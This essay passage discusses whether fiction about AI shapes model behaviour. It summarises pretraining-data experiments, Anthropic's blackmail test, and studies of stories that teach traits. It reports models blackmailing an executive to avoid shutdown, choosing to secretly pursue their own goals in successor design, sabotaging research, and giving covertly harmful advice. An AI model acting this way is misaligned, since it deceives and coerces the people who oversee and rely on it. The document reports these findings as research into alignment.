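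Fiction has also led to nonfiction writing about corrigibility. Yudkowsky's web story *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus* includes a world whose people have planned a limited AI, to be built only in an emergency and with every safeguard they can think of. Yudkowsky then asked LessWrong readers to write their own lists of safeguards, and *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* expands one of the replies. People can say that a character's behaviour isn't what they meant by "corrigible" long before they agree on a definition, and anyone who later proposes one can test it against those reactions.

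### The assumption that carries the conclusion

The drawback is that novelists don't list their premises. Elgin compares fiction to thought experiments and computer simulations, and says that nobody should trust a simulation that leaves out a factor that matters. Programmers can look through the code for a missing factor, but it is harder to find one in a novel like *Red Heart*. The Bayesian Investor Blog complains that the story implies, "without much justification", that humanity might have to give up on letting a large number of people influence the leading AI. Readers can't tell from the novel whether that follows from the nature of corrigibility, the Chinese setting, or a thriller's need for a small cast.

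Even a technical mistake can survive for years in a story. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Durham wants to prove that he has only one possible past. He plans to start an artificial universe, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, in a "Garden of Eden" state, which no earlier state could have produced. He thinks that if he could later trace his history back to that state, no other history could explain his experience. In 2009, fifteen years after the novel appeared, the mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out to Egan that a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill undermines the plan, because any such grid with a Garden of Eden state also has other states with more than one possible past.

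For a finite grid, this follows from counting. If there are 1,000 possible states and the rules never produce one of them, the 1,000 states have at most 999 successors, so at least two must lead to the same state. Nobody can tell from that state which one came before it. Moore and Myhill showed that the result also holds for infinite grids, where the counting argument doesn't work. If Durham's plan had appeared as a numbered argument in a journal, a specialist would probably have caught the error much sooner.

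Egan's greatest regret about *Permutation City* is a moral assumption. Durham's plan includes letting intelligent life evolve in the simulated world, and Egan realised only some years after publication that this would mean billions of sentient creatures struggling and dying. He now thinks anyone who did it would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt". This is a problem for Nussbaum's claim that novels train people to perceive what matters. Readers pay close attention to Durham and hardly any to the creatures, because Egan focused on Durham and had not yet recognised that the creatures would suffer.

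Readers can look for a story's hidden assumptions by changing its details, as Dennett advised and as Harms suggested in similar terms to 80,000 Hours. For example, Yunna reports Bai's secret to one man. If she answered to a parliament instead, half its members might ask her to keep something from the other half. Neither the scene with Bai nor the requirement to keep her principal informed settles what she should do in that case.

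## How stories about AI affect the systems trained on them

Language models are trained partly on fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's model LLaMA were fiction. Training text also includes film summaries, forum arguments about robots, and much of the public debate about whether AI will turn against people.

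If an AI system learns how to behave partly from stories about robot revolts, those stories could help to bring about what they describe, even though their writers knew nothing about the future. The case against treating the stories as evidence rests on the assumption that they have no effect on the machines.

### How a model comes to play an AI

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Suppose a passage begins, "The captain told the ship's computer to open the door, but the computer". A model trained on many stories about disobedient computers will give "refused" a higher probability than one trained only on repair manuals. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a sermon, a recipe or a villain's speech equally well.

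In post-training, a company trains the base model on sample conversations and rewards the replies it prefers. This teaches the model to write as one character, the helpful assistant. Researchers call such a character a persona. According to one theory, the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training selects and refines one of them.

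Sample conversations can't cover every situation, so in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in March 2025 that this could cause "self-fulfilling misalignment". If people fill the internet with predictions that powerful AIs will have bad goals, models trained on them may become more likely to have such goals. Turner proposed experiments to test this, and in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* he describes the idea as still "pretty hypothetical".

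### Four versions of one model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They varied only what the training text contained about AI.

The first version used ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed the roughly 9 per cent of the text that was about AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL. The third used the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent computer-written documents in which AIs behave badly. In the fourth, about 1 per cent of the text came from documents in which AIs behave well when a lot is at stake.

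Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, asks the model to design its own successor and choose whether it will follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated training documents about similar situations, roughly 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned ones per question. They generated none for the other 1,503, so that they could test whether what the models learned would carry over.

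The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, before and after all four models went through the same post-training.

| Training text | Matching questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matching questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

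The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. The bad examples raised the rate by only six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. Random choice would also give the misaligned action 50 per cent of the time, so the model with bad examples may have been doing little more than guessing. The results from these four models are clear evidence that text can teach a model to choose well, but much weaker evidence that it can teach a model to choose badly.

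Tice and colleagues found better evidence of harm when they added the bad examples only at the very end of pretraining. This model was trained on about a tenth as many of them, but it chose the misaligned action 74 per cent of the time on the matching questions and 68 per cent on the held-out ones, well above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The timing of the documents evidently mattered more than their number. Good examples also worked best at the end, where they cut the rate on matching questions to 1 per cent.

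After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining unexpectedly made fewer misaligned choices than either the ordinary or the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear picture of it. But seeing bad examples did not always help. The models that saw them only late in pretraining still made misaligned choices most often after post-training, about 45 per cent of the time. The researchers could afford only one training run for each mixture, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

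The model with good examples got slightly worse, with misaligned choices rising from 9 to 13 per cent. Its post-training covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, but not AIs that deceive people or seek power. Ordinary methods can also produce a low score. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size, had more thorough post-training and none of the added documents, and it made misaligned choices on 15 per cent of the matching questions.

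The experiment doesn't show the effect of fiction alone. The added documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. The filter also removed serious articles about AI along with the stories.

### Fiction written for machines

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction by itself, using stories that Aaron Silverbook's project Hyperstition AI had generated for the purpose. Silverbook's *Silicon Morality Plays* describes the first collection, 5,000 novels with friendly AIs. Without a plot to follow, language models wrote poor novels because they opened storylines and left them unfinished, so Silverbook gave them outlines of existing works and some random plot devices. In one novel, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion that does not later turn evil.

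The second collection, described in *Special Persona Training*, has 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, featuring angelic beings who always help humanity. The settings range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The collection was meant to avoid AI's bad reputation rather than outweigh it. The internet is full of stories about treacherous AIs but has none about these beings, so developers could train a model on the new stories and then tell it that it was one of the beings.

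Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document describing how its model Claude should think and behave. Even in these stories, the need for a plot caused problems, because a story about opposing racism seemed to need a racist and one about preventing human extinction seemed to need a "Doctor Apocalypse".

Neither collection worked nearly as well as the documents Tice and colleagues wrote for their main experiment. The stories about angelic beings did help somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was one of these beings. Silverbook concluded that fiction seemed less effective than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good and that the model is one. He found his stories too repetitive for people to enjoy but "not nearly repetitive enough for ideal model training".

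This wasn't a fair comparison of fiction and repetition, however. The documents in the main experiment described AIs in the same kinds of situation as the test questions, whereas a story about Huckleberry Finn's companion is unlikely to involve designing a successor. Much of the text in fiction also describes scenery and other characters. Tice and colleagues mention both explanations, and add that their models may have been too small to apply a lesson from an everyday story to a high-stakes decision. A fairer test would present the same situations as stories and as plain statements, in the same number of words.

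### The blackmail test

Anthropic has had more success with stories. In its best-known test, which uses an invented scenario, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The AI can accept the decision or threaten to expose him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time.

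Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in a longer technical post with the same title. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a lack of safety training for situations like the test. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test gave the model tools and let it act alone. They think the model therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in that story would.

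A related test, in which an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research, gives some support for this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Post-training seems to have improved how the model plays Claude more than how it plays AIs in general. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

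Kutasov and colleagues then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of obviously fictional stories about AIs that follow the constitution. None of the stories dealt specifically with blackmail or resembled the tests. After the same brief training on conversations, this model misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on the stories.

They later wrote roughly 12,000 more stories, in which an AI with good "mental health" sets boundaries, handles self-criticism, and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

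It is hard to say how much of that fall came from the stories. If the stories cut the rate by a factor of 1.3, the documents alone would have brought it down to about 25 per cent, and the stories would account for 6 of the 46 points. If they cut it by a factor of 3, the documents alone would have brought it down to 57 per cent, and the stories' share would be 38 points.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but this is also poor evidence that training on stories helps, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations very similar to the test and used several other methods on later models.

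### Reasons and repetition

Kutasov and colleagues think stories help because a narrator can show a character's reasons as well as its actions. But their best evidence that reasons matter comes from conversations rather than stories. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI that had a chance to misbehave and didn't reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

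A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI faced no dilemma of its own but gave thoughtful advice to people who did, worked equally well. This training needed no plot, so an essay that explains its reasons might work as well as a story that dramatises them. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the successful stories had in common. They believe psychological health mattered, but admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

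Silverbook's preference for repetition conflicts less with Anthropic's results than it first seems to. Both projects found that a model can learn from text that states directly how an AI should behave. Many of Anthropic's stories were about ordinary conversations with difficult users, so they contained less adventure than Silverbook's novels. Anthropic also used much larger models, which may be better at applying what they learn from a story to a new situation.

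### Whether science fiction was the cause

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. They measured the effects of changing the AI's name and of adding good stories, but only inferred the role of science fiction. Good stories might have improved the model's behaviour even if its bad behaviour came from something else.

A company could test the inference directly by training two models on the same data, except with science fiction removed for one of them, and giving both the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues came closest to this with their filtered model, but they also removed nearly everything else about AI from its training data, and their models weren't capable enough for a test like Anthropic's.

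Some press coverage sounded more certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) was more careful in its text than in its headline, saying that Anthropic "thinks" the cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Such text would include news articles, blog posts and AI safety research as well as novels.

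Stories about people could also be responsible for this behavior, since human characters blackmail each other and fight to survive. *Story Imprinting* (2026) mentions earlier work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training documents had most influenced particular replies. For a reply in which an assistant said it didn't want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in the desert.

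### Learning from human characters

*Story Imprinting*, a paper from a team at the research group Truthful AI, tested whether stories with no AIs in them could change an assistant's behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of these stories, the person asking for advice insults the adviser, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on only harmless stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9 per cent.

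In another experiment, the adviser always gave good advice about spreadsheets, and only the narrator's descriptions of body language hinted at what the adviser felt. The trained model chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16 per cent of the time when the hints suggested dislike, and 66 per cent of the time when they suggested enjoyment. This supports Anthropic's view that narration can teach a model something that a character's words and actions leave out.

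The team also found that a model learns most from characters who resemble it. They trained a model on stories in which helpful people start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, while dismissive people start talking about crows. They also swapped the animals to make the comparison fair. In conversation, the model showed the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10 per cent. In preliminary trials, stories about AIs did not influence the model significantly more than stories about people.

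If ordinary training text works in the same way, the Terminator may do less harm than HAL, who is polite, knowledgeable and helpful until he turns on the crew. A vengeful doctor in a novel without machines might do as much harm as HAL. Removing stories about robots from the training text would then leave a large part of the problem in place.

These results also don't fully fit the persona selection model. If stories work by showing a model which kind of character it is, we wouldn't expect it to learn to talk about bees from people who are plainly not AI assistants. But the experiments used thousands of very similar stories, added after the model's normal training. When the team mixed the stories with ordinary text, some habits survived and others became much weaker.

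### Later training can undo the lesson

Tice and colleagues did not test training that rewards a model for completing difficult tasks, which is often part of real post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) followed up their experiment with this kind of training. The benefits of the added documents tended to disappear once the models had learned to reason at length, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests. In most settings, documents about badly behaved AIs helped as much as documents about good ones.

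That last result is hard to explain if models just imitate the AIs they read about. The documents may have made the subject more familiar, so that later training could build on it. This would also help explain why Tice and colleagues' model with bad examples did so well after post-training. But Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage when further training rewarded harmless behaviour. The kind of behaviour that later training rewards may matter more than the amount of training.

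The most detailed criticism came in September. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a job in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter that shares out the work fairly and ignores price. They then trained it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

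Baines and colleagues then repeated the training but changed 164 of the sample decisions, or 2 per cent, to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model's decisions now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. Its answers in conversation still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

They also tested whether documents could teach rules that the sample decisions left out. For two such rules, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. The improvement was smaller when the documents described the rules in general terms without showing anyone apply them. This modestly favours stories, which usually show a character dealing with a particular case.

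A shipping charter is an arbitrary set of rules, and a model may retain values better when much of its other training text supports them. Baines and colleagues also ran most of their experiments only once, and they expect that AI companies have better methods. Anthropic, for example, found that documents explaining a model's principles improved the results of later training at every scale it tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. But 164 contradictory examples were enough to override the charter, and ordinary post-training probably contains some contradictory examples too, such as rewards for finishing a task by dubious means.

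### Whether to keep warnings out of training data

Some readers of *AI 2027* objected that such scenarios shouldn't be published because future AIs might learn from them. The AI Futures Project replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Developers could also remove such warnings from training data, so publishing a warning doesn't mean that AIs have to be trained on it.

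There is some evidence for removing stories about AI from training data. Filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent in Tice and colleagues' base models. A warning may also teach the behaviour it warns against, because Baines and colleagues note that models sometimes fail to learn the negations in their training documents. For example, the sentence "An AI must never copy itself to another computer" might partly teach a model that AIs copy themselves.

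But the benefit of filtering shrank to four points after post-training. Once Tice and colleagues had added good examples, filtering the rest of the text made no consistent difference. Many of their good examples also show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so they have to describe the action. A model that had never seen discussion of misaligned AI would also be less useful to safety researchers, and might not recognise misalignment in itself or in other systems.

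The case for removing practical secrets from training data is stronger. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching. But filtering gives limited protection if the model can later find the same discussions on the web.

Fiction writers have little reason to censor themselves for fear of influencing AI systems. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or one part in four million of the text that Tice and colleagues used, and commercial models train on far more. Leaving one novel unwritten would barely change a model, but people could lose a lot. If *WarGames* had never been written, Reagan would not have asked whether something like it could really happen. Developers who worry about a story can filter it out, label it as fiction, or add better examples of AI behavior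 late in pretraining, without keeping the story from readers.
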